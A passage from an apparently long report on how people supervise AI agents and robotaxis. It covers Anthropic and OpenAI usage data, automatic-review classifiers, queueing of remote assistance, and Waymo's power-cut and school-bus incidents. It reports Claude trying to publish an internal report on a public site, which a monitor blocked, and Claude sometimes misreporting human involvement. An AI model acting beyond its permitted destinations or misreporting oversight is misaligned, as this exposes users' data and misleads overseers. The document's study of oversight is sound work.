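When she relies on interruptions, she is on the loop instead. The agent works until she stops it, so there is no delay when the work is going well. She can catch mistakes that may become obvious only after several steps, such as merging the records of people who merely share a surname. But she has to be watching, and she may be too late if a single command deletes a thousand records in a second.

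Answering an agent's questions requires less watching than any other way of directing it. The agent might ask whether two people at one address are the same customer, which the user knows but the database doesn't show. But the agent has to notice that it needs to ask, and if the user is at lunch, that part of the work waits until they return.

### What Anthropic measured

The most detailed public figures on how people combine these forms come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026. It uses whole sessions from Claude Code, mostly of software work, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) from Anthropic's public API, the service through which other companies build products on its models. The API data covered more kinds of work, but Anthropic couldn't link the calls into sessions. For privacy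 reasons, its researchers couldn't read the underlying data themselves, so Claude classified much of it.

The study measured the length of a turn, which runs from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. Anthropic suggests that a doubling of the user base and a return from holiday projects to more tightly defined office work may explain the decline.

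The long turns grew steadily longer, without jumps when new models appeared. Anthropic thinks this suggests that users were building trust and attempting more, and that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. It also cites a test by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that this figure isn't directly comparable with Claude Code's, because METR measured how long a human would need and Claude Code's figures are actual running times. METR's figure is also for a 50% success rate, and many people would want to check on an agent that fails half the time.

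Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

The API data also showed less human involvement in harder work. People had some part in 87% of the tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Overall, 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop. These figures are upper limits, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the calls in the sample, or about 8,000 actions, appeared irreversible.

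### Are experienced users watching?

Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions as a change in how users supervise agents. New users check each action before it runs, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, which the company calls a form of "active monitoring". This interpretation is plausible, since users have to notice something before they interrupt.

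The company offers other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more human input, regardless of how closely they watch. Claude Code's default settings also required newcomers to approve each action, so part of the shift may be people changing a setting to suit them. Software is easier to supervise than most work because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. In law or medicine, checking the output may take as much expertise as producing it.

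Longer turns could produce the same increase. If a user has a 5% chance of interrupting a turn, and turns double in length while the user watches no more closely, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%. Anthropic's article doesn't give turn lengths by users' experience level, so readers can't rule out this explanation.

The figures on experience cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from other users from the start. The two averages also don't show that the people who approve everything automatically are the same people who interrupt more.

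Among Anthropic employees, human interventions in Claude Code fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This decline can be consistent with the figures for interruptions per turn, which compare users by experience rather than tracking sessions over time. Fewer interventions may simply mean that the agent is making fewer mistakes.

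The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Whether this is good supervision depends on how many of those turns needed correction. To find out, somebody would have to count the mistakes that users should have stopped and how many of those they did stop. The study establishes that experienced users intervene differently, but it offers much weaker evidence that they supervise well.

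### Why the work stops

Claude sorted the reasons for stopping from 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical facts it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic data | 21% | Claude was too slow, had frozen or was doing too much | 17% |
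| To ask what an unclear or partial request meant | 13% | The user could now manage without more help | 7% |
| To ask for login details or access | 12% | The user preferred to do the next step personally | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The user changed the requirements | 5% |

At least 23% of Claude's stops were about access or approval, which even a more knowledgeable model would have to get from somebody. Most of the other listed stops were about information or preferences. People's reasons for interrupting the agent were more mixed. In about a third of interruptions, they corrected the agent or gave it information. Someone who interrupts because the agent is slow has been paying attention but may not have checked its work.

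Anthropic reports that Claude asked for clarification more often as tasks got harder, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its list of main findings makes a different comparison, stating that on the most complex tasks Claude stopped to ask more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Both claims can be true. According to Anthropic's later account, users interrupted only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones.

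The increase suggests that Claude can tell, to some extent, when a task is difficult. Anthropic warns that Claude may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect the count.

### Who makes the decisions

Counting interruptions and approvals misses much of the direction that people give in their ordinary messages. Anthropic's June 2026 report tries to capture this direction by attributing individual decisions. It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

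Users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. A bookkeeper could therefore approve every command automatically and still make most of the important decisions, such as what counts as a duplicate.

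Users who knew more about the task got more work from each message. Sessions that Claude rated as novice averaged about five actions per message, and those it rated as expert averaged about 12. Much of this gap comes from differences in the work. Each step on the five-point expertise scale added 9% more actions after adjusting for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model family. The four steps from novice to expert therefore added about 41%, compared with 140% before the adjustment.

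Experts also seemed better at rescuing sessions that had gone wrong. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. However, Claude judged both expertise and outcome from the same transcript. It may have rated some users as experts because they corrected the agent successfully, so the figures may overstate how much prior knowledge helps.

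### From approval to automatic review

By the summer of 2026, many users had stopped approving actions one by one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and that some 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands. About half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve certain commands in advance. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which in practice permits almost anything.

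Users approved 97% of the permission requests they saw, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in the same article, in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that users pay attention to them, but it doesn't show that users find the errors, since people may reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds.

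On 14 August Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. A classifier now checks each action and tries to block those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps.

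In one case inside the company, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user had to decide what to do next. Probably nobody would have written an instruction against this in advance. A person approving each command could also have caught it, but only by noticing where the upload was going.

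OpenAI has made a similar change. When a Codex user turns on Auto-review, a second agent reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox. It can approve low-risk requests, and high-risk ones if the user has given sufficient authority. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), writing on OpenAI's alignment blog, report that sessions then stop for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval.

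This saves people a lot of attention, but the reviewing model determines which actions they see. If it wrongly approves an action, they might not look at it until the damage appears. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour. But Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working infrastructure themselves.

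Companies and users choose these arrangements. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can deliberately set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. The change of default in August supports this, since it let the same model work much longer without a person.

### Larger tasks and several agents at once

OpenAI's figures on Codex show people delegating larger pieces of work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of active individual users who sent at least one request estimated at an hour or more of human work rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% by May 2026. For requests estimated at eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

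The sample contained 0.1% of individual accounts, all from people who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. The number of users with "at least one" large request also rises if people send more requests, but that alone can't easily explain twelvefold growth in the largest category. The researchers are OpenAI employees or contractors. Their main text doesn't report how often users approve actions or interrupt.

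People seem to give their broadest instructions first. The opening message of a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to request work that would take a person over an hour, and narrower refinements followed. More users are also storing instructions for repeated jobs, such as a team's writing standards or the steps of a regular report, in what OpenAI calls skills. The share of weekly users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. Skills save users from explaining the same job each time, but a mistake in a stored instruction will recur until somebody notices it.

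Most users outside OpenAI run one agent at a time. In the week before 11 June, 63.9% of individual users and 67.4% of those with business accounts never had two working at once for more than 30 seconds. Among OpenAI's own staff, only 10.7% kept to a single agent, and 28.6% had five or more running together. The median employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours on 11 June, but at the 99th percentile the total was about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. Nobody can watch every agent at that level of use, and people can interrupt only when they happen to see a problem. Johnston and colleagues note that OpenAI isn't a typical workplace, since its staff know the tools well and face no limits on how much they use them.

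## How many systems can one person direct?

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* reports that the company kept such figures confidential until it announced them in February 2026. Waymo's assistants only respond to requests and don't monitor cars in between, so the ratio is less alarming than it would be if each assistant had to watch 43 cars.

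Figures in the same announcement put a rough limit on how much help the cars receive. Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides and four million miles a week. Keeping seventy assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, which is about 1.8 minutes per ride, or one hour for every 340 miles. That is the most assistant time the average ride can use, and it probably uses less because the total includes time spent waiting for requests. These hours don't include the work of field staff who go to stranded cars.

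### Fan-out

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of systems that one person can direct. It depends on how long a system can work before it needs the person and how long each intervention takes. If a system works alone for a time N and then needs the person for a time I, the fan-out is

N / I + 1

because the person can attend to N / I other systems while the first works alone. A taxi that drives for 29.5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help has a fan-out of 29.5 / 0.5 + 1 = 60.

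Software agents often have a much lower fan-out. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. If a user needs 90 seconds (an invented figure) to read the result and write the next message, the fan-out is 1.5, so the user can't keep two agents busy. If turns lasted 45 minutes, as a few do, the fan-out would be 31. Short turns may help explain why most people in OpenAI's figures on Codex never ran two agents at once.

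The formula gives an upper limit. It assumes that systems need help one after another, but two cars may stop in the same second. It also leaves out the time people need to work out what a system was doing. A remote assistant sees a new scene with each request anyway, but a programmer returning to an agent's half-finished change may have to reread a lot first.

### Sharing a pool of helpers

When a company lets any available assistant take the next request, it can calculate how many people the requests will keep busy on average:

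vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × hours per request

Waymo hasn't published its request rate, so the rates in this example are invented. If each of 3,000 cars sends 2 requests an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, an average of 3,000 × 2 × 30/3,600 = 50 people are busy at any time. With 70 on duty, that leaves an average of 20 free.

This spare capacity is far more useful when assistants share requests. Suppose that requests arrive independently at random and that the time to answer them varies widely around 30 seconds. If each assistant handled 43 cars alone, they would be busy about 70% of the time. About 70% of requests would then have to wait, and the average wait across all requests would be about 75 seconds. If the same staff shared the same requests in a pool, fewer than 1% would have to wait, because an assistant would nearly always be free.

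This works only while the cars' problems are independent. Suppose that one event confuses 829 of the cars, and each of them now sends 12 requests an hour while the others still send 2. The requests would then need

(829 × 12 + 2,171 × 2) × 30/3,600 ≈ 119 people

The 70 assistants can answer 8,400 requests an hour, but 14,290 arrive, so at first the queue grows by almost 100 requests a minute.

The growth slows because a car waiting at one junction can't reach the next one and send another request. If the affected cars drive for an average of five minutes between requests and the others for 30, and assistants answer in order of arrival, the wait settles at about five and a half minutes. Around 770 cars are standing still at any moment. More than 300 of them are cars that the event didn't affect, perhaps in other cities, which have to wait because they share the same assistants. The company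 could reserve some staff for those cars, but the affected ones would then wait longer. Meanwhile the assistants would be answering more requests per hour than on any normal day, so a manager who watched only that number might think things were going well.

A queue also changes when a system should ask. Under the rule described earlier, the longer an answer takes, the less confident a system needs to be to act alone. If a mistake wastes 50 minutes and an answer takes half a minute, the system should act alone only when it is more than 99% confident. If the answer takes five and a half minutes, that threshold falls to 89%. A car that is 95% confident should therefore ask on a quiet day and drive on during a surge. This holds only if a mistake merely wastes time. At a junction with no working lights, a mistake could injure somebody, so asking may be right however long the queue is. It would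 be better then to find a way to make the car more certain.

### The San Francisco power cut

A real surge of this kind occurred on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it also asks a remote assistant to confirm that the car may go, and the car waits for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

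In a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Some traffic lights were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable difficulty with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars waited for replies at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began parking its cars or recalling them to the depot more quickly.

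Waymo doesn't explain why the surge came about five hours after the first lights failed. Nightfall may have contributed, since the sun set shortly before 5 p.m. The company also hasn't disclosed how many assistants were on duty that evening. Its fleet was somewhat smaller then, at more than 2,500 cars according to Republic World (2025). The invented example therefore shows only how such a queue can form.

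Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. In over 96% of these, the car later drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. Not all the stops happened at dark junctions, and Waymo lists other possible causes, such as congestion, erratic driving by others and ordinary waits behind stationary vehicles. It also points out that confirming whether a car really needed help would take an expert review of each stop. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if every stop had been at one of them, fewer than a quarter of the crossings would have involved a long stop.

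But the 96% figure is a poor measure of how much disruption the cars caused, because it counts a car that drove on after two minutes the same as one that drove on after 40. The cars stood still for at least 53 hours in total, and possibly much longer. According to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic. SFCTA's figure of "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled must be a count of stops, because only 829 cars were in the area.

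Lost connections, as well as the queue, may have slowed replies. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks and warns that driverless taxis could lose contact with the people who assist them. In its accounts, Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests and doesn't mention lost connections. The cause matters because more staff would shorten a queue but wouldn't help a car without a signal.

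### What happened to the city's calls

The power cut created a second queue, on the telephone line that Waymo provides for emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that dispatchers called the line 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, most of it probably on hold, and one person was on the line for 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had delayed answers on this line too.

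So callers who knew which cars most urgently needed to move had trouble telling anyone. One car stopped an ambulance that dispatchers had sent at 5:14 p.m. City staff called Waymo at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about that fire.

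The city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, cars blocked public transport, in one case delaying a transit vehicle by 41 minutes. SFMTA thinks its records miss many incidents, because staff were busy with the emergency, and acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage. The agency was asking the CPUC to require emergency plans from the companies, so it had a reason to stress the harm.

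The timing of the city's reports complicates Waymo's account. When the first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., a Waymo car was already blocking traffic there, and firefighters had to move it. The surge in requests began more than two and a half hours later, so it can't explain that stop. Reports were most frequent between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new trips, but the cars still had to leave the streets, and some may have had to cross dark junctions on the way.

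Waymo called the outage a novel challenge, but Smart Cities Dive reports that Philip Koopman, the engineer who analysed the Cruise collision, called the failure "entirely foreseeable". The city's filing supports him, at least about the telephone line. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had called Waymo five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response, and the company addressed the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

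### Fewer requests or more staff

Waymo's main fixes aim to reduce the number of requests. An alert now warns its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark a whole region as having no power. The software in each car there then has that information and less need to request help. One person can now give all those cars a fact that assistants had to supply one junction at a time in December, when hundreds of cars may have needed it. Waymo also told the supervisors that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a way to handle the most important problems first.

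A shared answer would help less after a major earthquake, when each street might have different damage for an assistant to study. In the transcript published as CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance called the power cut a possible "dress rehearsal" for such an earthquake. He doubted that any company could have enough remote staff for an emergency that comes without warning. Gruberg represents drivers who compete with Waymo, but the arithmetic supports him. If the 829 cars each sent 12 requests an hour and each request took two minutes, those cars alone would need 332 people. No company is likely to keep that many people on standby for a rare disaster, so it would have to take cars off the road instead, parking them out of the way before the queue builds up.

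Some California legislators would rather set staffing levels by law. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) describes a version of a bill that requires at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every three passenger vehicles. Another analysis from the California Legislature gives a ratio of one to five. The text changed as it moved through the legislature, so neither figure is necessarily final. Senator Dave Cortese's office urged Governor Newsom to sign the bill in *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*.

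If a one-to-three rule applied to all 3,000 of Waymo's cars, the company would need 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. The 829 cars in the invented surge need 83 people, so either ratio would be enough, with one to five providing 166 and one to three providing 276. On an ordinary day, though, an assistant with three cars would have about three minutes of work an hour. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* lists the ratio among the bill's "arbitrary and prescriptive mandates". The criticism is fair in that a fixed ratio ignores how often cars request help and how long answers take, so a company that halved its request rate would still have to employ just as many people.

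Lawmakers could instead limit waiting time and let companies decide how to meet the limit. California already does this for calls from emergency services. Companies have had to answer them within 30 seconds since July 2026, according to the state's Senate Appropriations Committee. The committee's summary describes no such limit for the cars' own requests, which formed the queue in December.

Outsiders have too little information to choose a good ratio. At the conference in January, the CPUC's judge asked Waymo how many cars had stopped, and its lawyer replied that the number was a trade secret. Waymo published it voluntarily three weeks later. At the supervisors' hearing on 2 March, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, although the company had published worldwide figures two weeks before. The CPUC hasn't settled the matter either. Its proposed *Track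 1A Decision* (2026), from September, covers subjects such as airports and permit reinstatement but not the power cut or remote staffing.

### Several software agents and one person

Someone who runs several software agents has the same problem on a smaller scale. One agent building a sales report might need to know which time zone defines a business day, while another building a checkout page needs to know whether customers can combine two discounts. The same person has to answer both questions. Unlike a car at a dark junction, an agent can often do other useful tasks while it waits, and Wang and colleagues built a mathematical model of how it should choose among those tasks.

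In the model, each agent has one task and lacks one fact. In every period, it can search old records for the fact, do work that doesn't depend on it, or wait. It can also send the person a question and keep searching or working until the answer comes. If it finds the fact first, it withdraws the question. The person is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each. Every period of delay carries a penalty, which is larger for urgent tasks, and so does every search, interruption and answer.

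As the earlier example from this model showed, each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. With the same probabilities, the chance drops from 30% for the first search to about 4% for the fifth and 2% for the sixth. After an agent with no other work has sent its question, it should search again in a period when the person is unavailable only if

chance of success × (cost of an answer + cost of delay per period / availability) > cost of a search

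Suppose the agent incurs a penalty of 1 for each answer from the person, 1 for each period of delay and 0.1 for each search, and the person is available half the time. The average wait is then two periods, so a successful search avoids a penalty of 1 + 2 = 3. Another search is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 0.1/3, or about 3.3%. The agent should therefore stop searching after five failures.

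When the agent should send its question depends on the penalty for interrupting the person. If the penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately and search while it waits. If the penalty is 8, the agent should ask only after three failed searches.

Agents have more reason to ask early when they have other work to do. In one example, giving an agent one extra unit of work raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50% to 75%, even though the agent followed the best policy in both cases. In another, letting agents withdraw questions raised the chance by the same amount but lowered the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55. A rising help rate can therefore mean that agents are using a person's time better, and a company that rewards low help rates may get slower work.

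### Why nobody can rank the questions one by one

Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on a question's urgency and the chance that the agent finds the answer itself always gives the best order when the person answers the highest score first. The right choice also depends on which other questions are waiting.

The example has three tasks. Task A costs 4 for each period of delay, and a search has a 75% chance of finding its missing fact. Task B costs 1 per period, and a search has a 10% chance of finding its fact. Task C costs 0.5 per period, and only the person can supply its fact. The person is always available, and one search shows whether the records contain a fact. The table gives the expected total cost depending on which question the person answers first.

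| First answer goes to | Only A and B waiting | A, B and C waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.100 | 7.650 |
| B | 6.135 | 7.360 |
| C | – | 7.860 |

With only A and B waiting, the person should answer A first because it is more urgent. B's search will probably fail, but the penalty for making B wait another period is only 1. With C also in the queue, the person should answer B first. There is then a 75% chance that A's agent finds its own answer in the meantime, which leaves the person free for C. If the person answers A first, there is a 90% chance that both B and C still need the person afterwards. A score based on each task alone cannot produce both orders, because A and B are the same in both cases.

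Calculating the best choice for every combination of tasks quickly becomes impractical as their number grows. The researchers' Pairwise Coordination Policy solves the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair, then combines the results. For two tasks i and j, it calculates

price of sharing = cost of i and j with one person − cost of i with its own person − cost of j with its own person

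Suppose two tasks can only wait for the same person, who is available half the time, and each period of delay adds a penalty of 4 for one task and 1 for the other. The person should answer the more urgent task first, so the other waits an average of two extra periods, and sharing the person adds a penalty of 2. The policy estimates the future penalty for a whole set of tasks by adding up the penalties for each task alone and the extra penalties from sharing for every pair. In each period, it chooses the actions with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future penalties.

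### How much the policy saves

On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average 0.07% higher than that of the best possible plan, and 1.87% higher in the worst case. Its cost was 18.2% lower than under a rule where agents never search and ask about the most urgent task first, 28.7% lower than when each agent searches once before asking, and 30.6% lower than when agents ask in random order.

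These simple rules are easy to beat, however. The full policy improved by only 1.1% on a stronger alternative, which makes the same kind of calculation for each agent but ignores the fact that they share one person. For someone with three or four agents, most of the benefit therefore comes from deciding sensibly when each agent should search and when it should ask, rather than from coordinating the agents. Coordination matters more in larger groups, where the improvement rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

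The researchers also gave a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, purchasing tasks in which it had to find the cheapest supplier that could deliver in time. It made no errors in 640 choices. When searches were expensive, the full policy cost 11.2% less than the one that ignored sharing if the person was available only a quarter of the time, and the same if the person was always available. Each setting had only ten sets of tasks, and the savings varied widely between them. A script that always gave the right answer stood in for the person, and the researchers had written the documents so that an agent could tell whether a search had succeeded.

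The model assumes that agents know what they lack, never act on a guess and never find a wrong answer, whereas the agents in HiL-Bench often failed to notice that anything was missing. The policy also needs estimates of how likely each search is to succeed and how often the person is available. With wrong values for these, its average cost stayed within 0.74% of the best possible, but in one case it was 10.26% higher. When the estimate of the person's availability was too low, the policy did slightly worse than the version that ignored sharing.

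Its assumption of independence is harder to defend in an emergency. In the model, one agent's search doesn't affect another's, and each answer resolves only one task. But if a company's database goes down, ten agents may need to know when it will be back. Under the policy, the person would answer their ten questions one at a time, in a sensible order, even though a single message to all ten would be enough.

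## How well do people perform when they are called on?

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, hinged signs requiring other drivers to wait, were out. An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The taxi sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

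These facts come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but can't order companies to act. No crash occurred. The assistant's answer was plainly wrong, but the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the findings, because the NTSB hasn't yet determined a probable cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January, when the investigation opened, that it could take 12 to 14 months.

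### Why the answer was wrong

The assistant worked in Novi, Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines doesn't explain the mistake. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks in its report whether the assistant held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered an outdated picture, but it doesn't mention Michigan. A delay is unlikely to have caused the mistake, because the signal normally takes a fraction of a second and the taxi had already stopped for the bus before it sent its request.

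The wording of the prompt may have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so a "No" doesn't show which one the assistant was answering. It also leaves out what the taxi will do with the answer. An assistant who is unsure should keep the car waiting, because a wrong "No" could have led it to hit a child, and a wrong "Yes" would only have held up an empty car for perhaps a minute. The NTSB doesn't say whether the assistant could answer "I can't tell".

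Nor does it say what the assistant could see or how long they looked. A strobing light is dark part of the time, so somebody who glances at the video without rewinding it may miss a flash. The traffic could also have misled the assistant. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it after the taxi stopped, and a fourth passed before the assistant replied. Bus lights were a known difficulty, since Waymo had met the school district in December to discuss collecting data on them, according to Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*

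In its letter to the senator, Waymo says it tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition and bans personal devices from the operations floor (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). These measures make some simpler explanations less likely. The company also logs every interaction, so investigators should be able to find out what was on the assistant's screen.

The software's part is harder to excuse. It had stopped correctly by itself, which suggests that it had some evidence of a school bus with its signals on, and then it let one word override that evidence. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software put the chance of active signals at 90%, and that assistants answer this type of question correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

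0.90 × 0.02 / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

At those odds the taxi should stay where it is, even though the assistant is nearly always right. If a second assistant also says "No", the chance falls to about 0.4%, provided the two don't share a cause of error, such as a poor picture. If the software's initial estimate had been 50%, a single "No" would have lowered it to 2%. Nobody outside Waymo knows what the initial estimate was, or whether the software uses answers this way.

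Earlier violations had a different cause. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a software release from August 2025 had changed how its cars predict what others will do. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then classified themselves as blocking it and drove on. The company linked 12 citations to this behaviour and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. The car in January therefore already had the fix, which didn't address wrong answers from people.

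The regulator now doubts that the fix was adequate. It opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Neither article reports how many of the later incidents involved remote assistance.

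One bad answer is weak evidence of how often assistants are wrong. According to the NTSB, after a Waymo car braked but still struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, an assistant in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Nobody at Cruise's assistance centre seems to have done as much in 2023. Waymo says that its cars safely pass thousands of school buses a week, but it hasn't published an error rate for its assistants. Better evidence about human performance comes from experiments and from other kinds of automation.

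### The irony of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that has shaped this research ever since. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest, including the most difficult cases, to a human operator. Better automation leaves the operator less prepared to take over when it fails. The operator gets less practice because the machine does the ordinary work, and knows less about the plant's current state because someone who isn't running it has little reason to follow it closely.

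Remote assistants avoid part of this problem because they answer unusual questions all day, and may see more strange roadworks in a month than an ordinary driver sees in years. But they begin each request without the context a driver builds up along the way. A driver who had watched the bus slow down, switch on its lights and open its door would hardly have needed to ask what it was.

Situation awareness means perceiving and understanding the relevant facts about one's surroundings. People tend to lose this awareness when they stop controlling a system, and they need time to recover it. In Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The range matters more than the average, because a design that allows ten seconds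 would suit many drivers but still fail the slowest. However, the experiment measured how soon people took the wheel, which they can do before they understand the traffic.

Skill declines more slowly, and the best-known recent evidence of this decline comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight suspicious areas on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, some in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the rest in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

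That is a large drop among experienced doctors in a short time. It fits the idea that they came to rely on the highlighting, but the study was observational, so the patients or the workload may also have changed between the two periods. It didn't follow the doctors long enough to show whether they would recover with practice. The result also concerns a visual skill that doctors had used constantly before the AI arrived. A programmer who delegates to an agent may lose fluency in writing code but keep the ability to judge it, or may lose both.

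### Accepting what the machine suggests

Even people who have kept their skills may not use them when a machine has already offered an answer. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions and made some of them wrong.

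| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

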